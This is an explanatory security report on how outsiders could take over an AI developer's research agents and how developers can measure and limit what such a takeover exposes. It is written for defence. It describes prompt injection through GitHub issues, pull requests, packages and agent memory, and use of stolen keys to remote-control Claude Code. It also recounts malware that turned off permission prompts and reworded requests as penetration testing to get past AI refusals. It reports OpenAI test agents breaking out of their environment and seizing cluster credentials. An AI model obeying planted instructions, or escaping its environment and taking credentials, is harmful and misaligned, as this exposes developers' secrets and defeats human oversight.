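# Limiting what an intruder can reach through an AI developer's research agents

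## What AI research agents do and why developers divide their networks

A research agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools to read and write code, launch experiments and analyse the results. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use these agents to help build their next models. The work requires access to source code, training data and computing clusters. In a takeover, an outsider gets the same access by gaining control of an agent session, an agent's credentials or the systems that run the agents. The severity of a takeover depends mostly on the agent's reach, which is all the assets it can get to, directly or through other systems. Developers limit reach by dividing their code, data, systems and people into compartments, so that access to one gives no access to another.

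Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are an obvious target for theft, since whoever copies them has the model. A less obvious target is algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. An insight may take up only a few lines of code or one paragraph in a chat channel, so a thief can steal it without a large download. Anthropic treats such knowledge as worth hiding. In November 2026, it redacted parts of an outside study of how fast its research was moving. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

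### One task, from request to result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new learning-rate schedule (the rule for how large a step training takes at each point) would make a mid-sized training run more stable. She gives the task to an agent and leaves it to work while she has lunch. The example is invented, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists research code, technical help and monitoring runs among the work the company's researchers give to agents.

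Her request goes first to the orchestrator, the service that starts agents, passes on their tool calls and often holds or issues their credentials. The orchestrator checks her login and opens a sandbox, an isolated machine or container in which the agent's commands run. It then sends the request to the model service, which runs the model and returns the first action. So far, the only permission used is her right to start an agent. What the agent may do next depends on whose rights it uses. Under delegated access, it acts on her behalf and within her rights. The developer can also give agents an account of their own, in which case the agent's rights do not depend on hers.

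The agent needs read permission on the code host to copy the repository into the sandbox. If that permission covers the company's whole code base, the agent can read all of it, even if the task requires less. The agent edits the training script and, to test the edit, installs a software library from a package mirror, an internal copy of public libraries. The mirror is a typical shared service, used by people and agents in several compartments. The agent needs write permission to send the edited script back to the code host. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge into the main code base, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). However, an experiment can run from an unmerged branch, so its code may not have been reviewed.

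Next the agent submits the job to the cluster, which requires only permission to queue jobs against her team's quota. The job then runs on other machines under its own identity, which may have access to training data and saved weights that the agent can't reach from its sandbox. Anyone who can choose the code in a job therefore gets that job's permissions.

During the run, the agent reads the run's logs and metrics, which requires read permission on stores that may also hold other teams' output. Other people and programs write some of the text in those logs, so they are one way to carry out prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as instructions. Finally, the agent posts a summary and a plot to the team's chat channel, which requires write permission on the messaging system. The post can include anything the agent read earlier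 in the task.

Developers can give agents wider access than this. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tried one environment setting at a time, and in about two hours found the debugging flag responsible. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days. Anthropic presents the story as evidence of skill, but the access Claude was given also matters for security. A fault in tens of thousands of jobs probably affects many teams, and an agent can trace it only if it can see into their jobs.

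### The agent platform and where credentials sit

The agent platform is everything that runs the agents: the model service, the orchestrator, the sandboxes, the credential store and the shared services. Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that people and programs use to prove their identity to a system. Any part of the platform can hold them.

| Part of the platform | What it does | Credentials that can sit there |
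|---|---|---|
| Model service | Runs the model and returns its next action | Keys for loading the weights; any secret that strayed into the text the agent has read |
| Orchestrator | Starts sessions and passes on tool calls | Employees' delegated tokens; its own right to request more |
| Sandbox | Runs the agent's commands | Tokens in files and settings; the identity of the machine underneath |
| Credential store | Keeps secrets and issues them on request | Potentially every credential on the platform |
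| Shared services | Supply packages, builds and cached web pages | Administrator accounts; the signing keys with which a service issues new tokens |

Where a credential is kept affects who can steal it. If a token is inside the sandbox, any command that runs there can read it, including one an intruder has inserted. If the orchestrator instead keeps the token and adds it to each outgoing request, the sandbox never holds it, and an intruder in one session can misuse the token only while controlling that session. The drawback is that the orchestrator then holds live tokens for everyone.

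Developers mostly do not publish how they settle such questions on their own platforms. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research primer on AI systems that companies use only in-house, acknowledged a significant information gap about how companies organise that use. OpenAI filled part of that gap with a technical report in August 2026, published after agents under test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI's container service gave each training or evaluation run its own container, with a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, though the exact configuration varied by workload. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Containers fetched libraries through internal mirrors, including a copy of JFrog's Artifactory, instead of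 contacting public package registries. Some workloads could also read web pages through a central cache.

Each run had its own container, but many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, by design. Credentials deeper in the network gave more valuable access. When agents gained administrator control of a cluster in July, they also obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets manager, its cloud identity service and its build platform. An intruder with the same control of the cluster would have found the same tokens, although no outsider was steering those agents and the environment was used for training and testing rather than for running researchers' everyday coding agents.

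Research also depended heavily on that one service. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service, then restored it under tighter restrictions. The computing power in use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply while teams revised their workflows.

### Compartments and the assume-breach rule

One compartment might contain the code and data for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) and part of the cluster, with access limited to the forty people who work on pretraining. An intruder who steals one of their passwords can reach only that compartment, unless a shared service gives access to others.

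In August 2026, OpenAI set a boundary of this sort around a single model, Astra, after early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. From August 7, the company required Astra to run in higher-security research environments. In the following week, the allocation of processors to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI thinks this pattern is consistent with researchers switching to models outside the restriction. The figures cover only one week at one company, but they give some idea of how much a hard boundary disrupts research and how readily researchers shift to work outside it.

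Developers can also divide access by person. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access to the most capable in-house systems, based on need and potentially on security clearance. This suits their main worries, which are AI systems that escape human control and companies that quietly gather too much power. Such tiers only partly protect against an outside intruder, because they limit who may start an agent but not what the agent may access once it is running.

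Security engineers use compartments together with a design rule called "assume breach", which means supposing that an intruder is already inside and limiting what the intruder can collect. The designer picks a component, such as the package mirror, supposes that the intruder fully controls it, and lists everything the intruder could reach from there. If the list is too long, the designer changes the design, even if the mirror has no known flaws. OpenAI now describes its new research architecture in these terms, saying it is designed to account for the compromise of any single workload, service or computing node, including through undiscovered flaws, and relies on several independent layers of control.

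The rule would be sensible against a thief who breaks in once, takes what one account can open that day and leaves. It matters much more against an intruder who stays for months, because other people's credentials and results keep passing through the systems he controls. Suppose a server on the platform has a 5 percent chance each week of handling a credential for the pretraining compartment. An intruder who controls the server for one week will probably not see one. If he stays for 26 weeks, and the weeks are independent, his chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74 percent. These numbers are invented, but with any constant weekly chance above zero, his overall chance approaches certainty the longer he stays. A compartment boundary that keeps all pretraining credentials off that server reduces the weekly chance to zero, so waiting does not help him. Replacing credentials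 regularly helps less, since an intruder who is still inside can collect the new ones.

How long an intruder keeps access matters a great deal for algorithmic insights, because researchers produce new ones every week. A thief who copied everything in March has only the methods developed by then, and the faster the developer's research moves, the sooner those methods are out of date. An intruder who still has access in September can also copy the methods developed since March. The length of access matters less for model weights, because one complete copy is the whole loss.

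### How much of the work agents do

Nearly all the figures on internal agent use are self-reported. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, aims to measure how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents and where the computing power goes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The term comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI and means that the AI does most of the task while a person gives a broad instruction and supervises. Anthropic derived the share from internal work records such as Slack messages, and found no area in which Claude worked fully on its own.

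Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that over 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or some 370 a second, and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. A person would therefore be unlikely to review an intruder's session unless the automated systems escalated it.

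Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. An intruder who can steer what agents write could therefore tamper with most new code, unless review catches the changes. The figure does not show how much agents can change the code base without a person's approval.

OpenAI uses a different measure, the agent-workday, based on a standard eight-hour day. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at list prices, and a growing number run four or more agents at once. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. In the post with these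 figures, OpenAI does not say what the agents may read, change or launch. A security designer needs that information because three agent-workdays spread across twenty compartments create a very different exposure from the same amount of work inside one.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of Anthropic. After about eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving around twice as fast as a year earlier. Humans remained in control, with AI serving largely as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models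 had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The models behind the speedup are unreleased. A model service has to load a model's weights to run it, so a platform that serves unreleased models to staff is very close to the weights that are hardest for an outsider to get any other way.

### One platform across many compartments

An employee usually works in a few areas and may have accounts for two or three compartments, so a thief with her password can reach those. A shared agent platform serves the pretraining group, the safety group, the people who run the clusters and everyone else, so its sessions together need credentials for every compartment in which anyone uses an agent.

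A single platform for every team's agents is cheaper to run than twenty separate ones. A monitor that checks every action before it takes effect is also easier to maintain when all actions pass through one place, and agents that troubleshoot infrastructure are useful partly because they can follow a fault from one team's system into another's. A developer that splits the platform along its compartments loses some of that convenience and has more copies of the monitor to maintain. But on a shared platform, the orchestrator and the credential store connect compartments that no single employee's account connects, so an intruder who controls either one can wait there for each team's agents to start work.

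## How an outside intruder takes control of research agents

An intruder who wants to control the orchestrator can start elsewhere, by taking over one agent session, one identity (an account and the keys and tokens that authenticate it), or the agent platform itself. Which of these he takes over determines what he needs beforehand and what the developer must do to remove him.

| What he takes over | What he needs first | What he controls afterwards | How long it lasts |
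|---|---|---|---|
| One session | A place to put text that the agent will read | Whatever that session's tools and permissions allow | Until the session ends, or longer if the text gets into the agent's memory |
| One identity | A copy of a key or token | Whatever the credential permits, often from his own machine | Until the credential expires or the developer cancels it |
| The agent platform | A flaw in the orchestrator or a shared service, or an administrator's credential | Every session and credential that passes through the part he holds | Until the developer finds him and rebuilds the affected systems |

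### Planted instructions in one session

An intruder can take over an agent's session without an account with the developer, by writing instructions where the agent will read them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM Research did this in 2025 to a proprietary assistant that diagnoses bugs in GitHub repositories. The testers needed only the right to open an issue, which is a bug report attached to a repository. They wrote instructions into the issue in a form that GitHub does not display. The repository's owner would see an ordinary bug report and ask the assistant to look into it. The assistant would then read the raw text, including the hidden part, and run the testers' commands.

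The assistant's developers had two safeguards. They treated the owner's request as consent to anything the assistant then did, but that consent meant little when the owner could not see the instructions. They also limited the assistant to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands could start other programs.

An intruder in this position controls the session only loosely. He cannot watch the agent or correct it unless the agent can send text back to him. The IBM assistant could, because it posted detailed comments on the issue even when an attack failed. Anyone could install the assistant, so an attacker could have practised on his own repositories before trying someone else's.

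An intruder's control of an agent normally ends with the session. In the IBM test it could have lasted longer, because the sandbox allowed connections to the internet. The testers had the assistant connect to their own server, which let them type commands themselves. Through the sandbox they got from the session into the underlying platform, where they could reach internal systems, including cloud storage with copies of other customers' repositories. They worked on an isolated copy of the service, so no customer lost anything.

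### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Older software had a similar problem, which programmers have mostly solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains why the same remedy is not available for language models. He is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the post in December 2025. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of tokens (words and pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark outside text as data, or train the model to give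 that text less authority, but the model still processes it in the same way as its instructions. The post concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and advises designers to limit the damage a successful injection can do. If an agent has tools, the worst case is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to them.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, gives the same diagnosis. The researchers also conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to tell instructions from data. They have no proof, but their evidence is that attackers who adapted to a defence have so far kept beating it, whether the defence marked off the data or tried to detect instructions inside it. Controls outside the model, which track what an agent has read and restrict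 what it may do next, could still work if the conjecture is true.

An attack's success rate means little unless we know which model was tested, how many attempts were made and whether the attacker could change the text after a failure. Suppose that planted text takes over an agent 1 percent of the time and that attempts are independent. If 500 sessions read the text, the chance that at least one follows it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. At a developer with tens of thousands of agents at work, 500 sessions could read the text in a day.

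The assumption of independence probably overstates the attacker's chance of success if all 500 sessions run the same model on the same text, since a model that ignores the text once is likely to ignore it again. It may understate the chance for an attacker who learns from each failure. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes a small example of such learning, which the company's researchers presented in August 2025. They planted a command in a GitHub issue, and a demonstration agent from Anthropic ran it. Cursor, a coding tool, detected the same attempt, warned the user and refused. The researchers then succeeded with one change of approach. They moved the harmful code into a software package and opened a pull request (a proposed change to a repository) that added the package. When a user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, it installed the package to test the change, which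 gave the researchers control of the user's machine. This shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would work against a current model.

### Where research agents meet strangers' text

Researchers build on other people's code, data and papers, so a research agent reads much more outside material than an agent that answers questions about a company's holiday policy from documents the company wrote.

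One way an intruder can take control of a research agent is by hiding instructions in a third-party repository. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which someone hid instructions in a code file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the file, collected secrets such as API keys (the keys a program uses to call an online service) from the developer's machine, and leaked them through a network command that did not require the user's approval. A research agent reads the same kind of file when it copies a public repository to reproduce a published result.

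Keeping agents from reading issue trackers and pull requests is harder than it seems. In 2025, Cursor's built-in instructions told the agent to "strongly prefer" information from pull requests over the version history it could read from the command line. Anyone can write a pull request on a public project, so an agent following these instructions could read text written by an intruder.

Software packages are more dangerous than text because installing one can run its author's code immediately, even if the model would have resisted a planted instruction. An internal package mirror does not prevent this by itself, since it can copy a malicious release.

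Papers and datasets should work in much the same way as these other routes. This is an inference from how models process text, whereas the attacks through issues, packages and code files have all worked in tests. The NCSC post gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. An agent that surveys fifty preprints is reading fifty documents that could hide instructions in the same way. A dataset's size also helps the attacker, because nobody reads most of the rows. An agent that opens some of the data to find out why a training run failed may be the first to read those rows.

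A takeover can last longer if the agent has persistent memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next. Researchers at Cisco planted a harmless instruction in Claude Code's memory to begin every response with a particular phrase, and it did so each time. They concluded that the agent gave its memory the authority of system-level instructions. According to *When the AI Forgets What It Knows*, a blog post on the work, the compromise persisted across all projects, sessions and reboots until Anthropic fixed the flaw. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar attack on ChatGPT's Mac app that began with an untrusted document or web page and afterwards sent all of the user's conversations to the attacker's server. If a research team's agents share a memory, one poisoned note could reach every colleague's sessions.

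### Stolen keys and tokens

In an identity takeover, the intruder uses a copied credential himself, so he does not have to deceive a model. He may also avoid the monitoring built for agents, because a system that checks each agent's actions won't detect someone who takes an agent's token and uses it to access the code host directly.

Coding agents have created new places for credentials to leak from. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the tool can save the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the security firm Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub. About 1 percent of them, 1,122 files, held at least one real secret, with 1,379 different secrets in total. Most belonged to individual developers, and Apiiro did not test whether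 the credentials still worked.

Thieves quickly test the keys they steal. Wiz, a cloud security company, traced two cases in which companies lost keys for AI models through a hosting platform. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that in both cases the first unauthorised use was a single request, made within 30 minutes. Heavy use began four days later in one case and seven in the other. A developer who notices the first request has several days to cancel the key, but one request is easy to miss. Researchers at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant observed thieves deliberately keeping their test requests too small to set off alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

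Cancelling the key ends this kind of takeover only if the thief has not already used it to create another way in. Some of the intruders in the Google and Mandiant cases created extra accounts, and one disguised an account as an internal tool for reducing bills.

### Darktrace's laboratory test

A stolen key can also let an outsider direct a coding agent remotely. Darktrace, another security company, demonstrated this on a simulated company network and published the results in November 2026 as *Living off the AI*. Help Net Security describes the attack in *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*. The researchers took the Claude credentials stored on a developer's machine that they had already compromised. They then wrote a job in one of Anthropic's memory stores, which are text files that the company's service keeps so that agents can remember things between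 sessions. Claude Code read the job on the developer's machine, carried it out, and returned the result through the memory store.

They gave the agent nine jobs in plain English. It mapped the network, found a working employee account and copied a 1 GB file out of the network. All the commands and stolen data passed through the Anthropic address that Claude Code contacts whenever it uses its model, so a firewall that allows the agent to work would also have allowed this traffic.

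Darktrace had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, and the technique did not rely on a flaw in Anthropic's platform. It requires a compromised machine, which is a serious limitation because an intruder who has one can already do a good deal of harm. With the agent, he doesn't have to choose each command, and his traffic is hidden among the agent's own. He could reach the memory stores with a standard API key but not with a login through OAuth, a system that issues tokens with limited permissions. Darktrace tested only Claude's platform, although its chief AI officer said that OpenAI has an equivalent of the file-upload service.

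### The malicious Nx packages

Criminals have already tried to use developers' own AI tools against them. Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about 6 million installs a week. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the company's account of the incident, that attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated checks on GitHub and stole the token Nx used to publish its packages. On August 26, 2025, they published malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours. Once installed, the malicious packages searched the machine for sensitive data, tried to get AI tools such as Claude and Gemini to help, and uploaded what they found to public GitHub repositories.

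The attackers' program was already running on the machine, so it could start the AI tool itself, with the permission prompts turned off, and ask for a list of interesting files. The attackers therefore did not need prompt injection.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* uses a sample of the leaked data to assess how well the AI search worked. About half the victims had at least one of the AI tools installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of requests, and the attackers got more refusals when they reworded the request as penetration testing. Default limits on which folders the tool could open stopped almost a quarter of the requests to Gemini. The AI search got data out in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files it took contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. The whole attack exposed more than 2,000 such secrets, so most came from the conventional part of the program, which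 copied tokens and settings from their usual locations.

This rate was measured in a real attack, and the attacker adapted, using at least three versions of the request. But it reflects the tools of August 2025. Newer models may refuse more often, and they may also search better when they don't refuse.

The stolen tokens lasted much longer than the packages. More than a day after GitHub took down the repositories containing the leaked secrets, almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. That share fell to about 5 percent only after GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk. In the meantime, the attackers used the tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, and Wiz found thousands of valid credentials in those repositories.

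### The orchestrator and shared services

Between October and early November 2026, at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications reported security incidents. Wiz's *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine as of October 30, and Infobae reports the rest. Attackers repeatedly targeted environment variables, the settings in which these platforms keep their customers' keys and passwords. Northflank, one of the platforms, asked its customers to assume that all their environment variables had leaked and to replace the credentials. Wiz did not find a common flaw or enough evidence to blame one group.

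Attackers also look for model gateways, which pass requests from many users to AI models and hold the keys to those models. Amazon found that criminals had run AI agents for about a month to steal keys from gateways and app builders exposed to the internet. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* adds that the agents graded each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. Amazon cautioned that the attackers had not necessarily broken into every target on their lists.

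An intruder can also get in through a supplier. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, used an outside cloud provider for some of its development work. Intruders attacked that provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran their own job and took datasets and billing records, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. This was the company's second breach that month.

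Cursor, a Fireworks customer, had given Fireworks an access key to a read-only store of shared data, and Fireworks exposed the key. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes what happened next. The store held transcripts of coding-agent sessions, some of which contained credentials that nobody had removed. The intruder used these to get into several of Cursor's internal tools, where he found archived code and more credentials. On October 29 he used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace for add-ons, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that up to 5,000 developers received the extension, which tried to install a backdoor on their machines.

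The intruder started with a key that could only read one store and ended up able to send software to thousands of machines. A developer who checked only what that key permitted would have missed the danger, because the transcripts contained what the intruder needed to gain further access. These were all commercial services, and an AI developer's internal platform may be much better defended. But it also stores transcripts and credentials, and OpenAI's test agents got deep into that company's platform in July 2026 without an outsider directing them.

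Once an intruder controls such a system, the developer can't remove him just by issuing new keys. It also has to find him and then decide what to trust. Read and McCarthy list the dates of the incident at Brev, a platform owned by NVIDIA, as October 4 to 20.

### Whether a stolen employee account would do the same harm

A thief with an employee's password can already do most of what an intruder could do by taking over one session under delegated access, because the session can reach nothing that the employee can't. An intruder who takes over the platform can do much more, since no employee's account has every team's credentials. An identity takeover falls somewhere between, and how much worse it is than a stolen password depends on how the thief uses it.

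Agents are fast. In one of Wiz's two cases, a thief with a stolen key made about 800,000 calls to AI models in 30 hours, or about seven a second. In the other, some 1.7 million calls came from a single address in 13 hours. But those thieves appear to have been using or reselling model access, which gave them reason to make as many calls as possible. Someone stealing research would probably make fewer. A thief with a person's credentials can also automate his work. The Nx attackers exposed those thousands of private repositories with a simple script and tokens stolen from ordinary accounts.

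The bigger difference is that an intruder's activity looks more ordinary when it comes from a researcher's agents than from her own account. A researcher sleeps, takes holidays and reads a limited number of files, so heavy use of her account at three in the morning is suspicious. Her agents may well be busy then with a task she left them overnight.

Suppose a researcher opens 50 internal files a day and an alarm sounds if her account opens more than 500. A thief using her account can copy another 450 a day without setting it off, so he needs 200 days to copy 90,000 files. Suppose also that her agents read 20,000 files a day and their alarm sounds above 40,000. A thief using their credentials can copy another 20,000 a day, so he needs only four and a half days to copy the same number. He is about 44 times faster using the agents' credentials, even though their alarm is set at twice their normal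 use and hers is set at ten times.

An intruder who controls a research agent may not need to copy the files. If he wants algorithmic insights, he can have the agent search months of notes and send him a one-page summary. An intruder with only the researcher's password would have to read the notes himself or copy them out for his own model to read.

Using agents puts an intruder at one disadvantage, because a developer can record everything they do. The developer can log every tool call next to the task that led to it, and few companies could watch their staff that closely. Darktrace recommends comparing the commands an agent runs, and the amount of data it sends and receives, with what is usual for that agent. This should work well for an agent that only fixes one training script, since it has no reason to read another team's results. But it will work badly for an agent that troubleshoots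 the whole cluster, because almost anything it opens could be part of its job.

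## Calculating what a takeover would expose

A developer can work out in advance what an intruder would gain from a takeover. It maps its systems, drawing an arrow wherever control of one thing gives access to another, then follows the arrows from whatever the intruder takes over first. Everything they lead to is within the intruder's reach. Agent security researchers measure reach in much the same way. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, describes methods that count every resource a user or program can access in a graph of permissions. *MemSentry* (2026), a paper on poisoned agent memory, divides the number of components within reach by the total number.

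In *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, Taipale and Lainio (2026) weight each service by how much harm its loss would do, whereas a simple count would treat a cached web page and an unreleased model as equal losses. They add up the weights of everything the intruder can reach. Dividing that sum by the total weight of everything the developer has gives the weighted share of its assets that the takeover exposes.

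### Drawing the map

1. List the assets worth stealing, such as code, weights, data and research notes, and the compartment each belongs to.
2. List every identity that agents use. These include employees' delegated tokens, agents' own accounts, the accounts that cluster jobs run under, and the administrator accounts of the orchestrator and shared services.
3. Draw an arrow from A to B wherever someone who controls A can read B, change B or act as B.
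4. Choose a starting point and mark everything its arrows lead to. Then mark everything those things lead to, and continue until a round adds nothing new.
5. Add up the value of the marked assets, and repeat for every other starting point.

A computer can do the last two steps quickly, but finding all the arrows takes much longer. In *TAC*, Hu and Khurshid (2023) ran a similar calculation in under 40 seconds on a real company's Amazon cloud configuration, with 251 users, roles and services.

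Direct grants are the easiest arrows to find because the developer's access-control system already records them. For example, it records that an agent's account has read permission on a repository. *CloudLens* (2024) stores each such record in three parts: an identity, a permission, and the identity or data store that the permission applies to.

Other arrows come from rights that an agent inherits from a user. Under delegated access, each session needs an arrow to everything its researcher can open. Some companies instead give company-wide credentials to an agent that any employee can use. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) points out that an employee can then ask the agent for code she has no permission to open. The map needs an arrow from every employee who may use that agent to everything the agent can read, because a thief with even the most junior employee's password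 can read all of it through the agent.

Agents also start sub-agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if each agent passes on only some of its own rights, a sub-agent's reach is never larger than its parent's. A designer who enforces that rule can calculate the parent's reach and treat it as the upper limit for its sub-agents. But the proof covers only the rights that agents pass down, so a sub-agent may still reach further by calling a shared service that has its own rights.

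Shared credentials are easier to miss, because each account can look harmless by itself. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) examines a database that maps a company's code, with about 42 million entries, which agents query through dozens of tools. The tools all connected through one database session that did not check individual users' permissions, so any user who could log in could change the database as well as read it. A designer who drew a map of access from individual permissions would have missed this. The map also needs an arrow for the shared credential that many of OpenAI's test containers used to log in to the package mirror.

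The hardest access paths to find run through shared services, which use their own permissions to carry out others' requests. In Goel's example, an agent in a locked-down sandbox can start jobs on a build system. The jobs run with production credentials and wider network access, so the agent can use them to do things it can't do directly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore counts "services willing to act on its behalf" as part of what an agent can do, along with its credentials and network routes.

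Goel also tested this path with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and could run pipeline scripts, some of which leaked secrets. The agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs without safeguards. We can't estimate how common the problem is from ten runs in a set-up designed to expose it, but the runs are enough to justify drawing the arrow.

### Permissions that create more permissions

An intruder can add arrows to the map if he gets the right to change who has access to what. Hu and Khurshid use the 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank, as an example. The intruder controlled a server whose role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) was too broad. That role let the server switch to a second role, which could read the bank's stored data. The breach exposed more than 100 million customer records. A map limited to the permissions the server held at the start would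 not have shown that the intruder could reach those records.

To find such paths, Hu and Khurshid reviewed more than 14,000 operations in Amazon's cloud and identified 219 ways for permissions to pass from one type of account to another. An account may be able to request more permissions for itself, get another service to request them, or join a group that has them. It may also be able to change code that runs under another account or reset another account's credentials. For a research agent, submitting a job to a cluster is much like changing another account's code.

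Hu and Khurshid's program gives each account every permission it inherits, checks whether the new permissions open further paths, and repeats until nothing changes. They compared it with three existing tools on 500 invented configurations, each with a known path to a permission the attacker should not have. The existing tools missed 12, 20 and 26 percent of the paths. On a public set of 31 small cases, those tools missed between 29 and 39 percent. Hu and Khurshid also had configurations from two real companies, with paths of at least five steps, and none of the three existing tools found either path.

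Their own program found every path in all three sets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they wrote the 500 cases themselves with help from a language model, and a test set can't include paths nobody has discovered. Still, all three older tools failed on both real cases, which is a good reason to suspect that a developer's first map will miss some paths.

### An example with eight compartments

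Suppose an AI developer has eight compartments of equal value, and each employee can access one of them. These numbers are invented.

| What the intruder takes over | Average share of total value exposed |
|---|---|
| One employee's account | 1/8, or 12.5% |
| One agent session limited to that employee's rights | 1/8, or 12.5% |
| An agent account that can read every repository | 8/8, or 100% |
| An orchestrator holding tokens for 10 sessions | 74% |
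| An orchestrator holding tokens for 30 sessions | 98% |

The second row assumes that the session has no indirect paths to other compartments. The third assumes that access to a compartment's repositories gives access to everything valuable in it. This overstates the exposure of a compartment whose main asset is a set of weights stored elsewhere.

For the orchestrator, suppose each session works in one of the eight compartments, chosen at random. A given session has a 7/8 chance of not being in the pretraining compartment, so the chance that none of n sessions is in it is (7/8)ⁿ, and the intruder gets into it with probability 1 − (7/8)ⁿ. The same probability applies to each of the other seven compartments, so it is also the average share of total value he reaches. With 30 sessions, he has about an 86 percent chance of getting into all eight.

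Each of those sessions exposes only one-eighth of the total, so a designer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Narrow sessions limit the damage when an intruder takes over a single session, but they do very little when the intruder takes over the orchestrator and can use every session's tokens. Thirty is also a small number, because an orchestrator with tokens for one in a thousand of the agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform would have 30, by Ghaffary's figure.

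Some compartments use agents much less than others, but this protects them only when the orchestrator holds few tokens. If 1 percent of sessions work in the most secret compartment, an orchestrator with 30 tokens has a 26 percent chance of exposing it. With 300 tokens, the chance rises to 95 percent.

### Splitting the platform

The developer could instead give each compartment its own agent platform, with a separate orchestrator and credential store. If a single shared platform had a 1 percent chance of takeover each year, and a takeover exposed all eight compartments, the expected yearly loss would be 1 percent of total value. If each of the eight separate platforms also had a 1 percent chance, and each compartment held an eighth of the value, the expected loss would be 8 × 1% × 1/8, which is still 1 percent.

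Taipale and Lainio show that this holds more generally. If the systems that issue credentials are all equally likely to be taken over, the expected loss is the same however the developer divides its services among them. The division does affect how the losses are spread.

| Design | Expected yearly loss | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 1% | 1% | 1% |
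| Eight platforms that fail independently | 1% | 7.7% | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Eight platforms, with half of each one's risk from a shared flaw | 1% | 4.4% | 0.5% |

With eight independent platforms, the developer is more likely to lose something in a given year, but when it does, it will almost always lose only one compartment. The chance of losing two or more in a year is about 0.27 percent. A developer that could recover from losing one compartment but not from losing all eight should prefer the split, even though its expected loss is the same.

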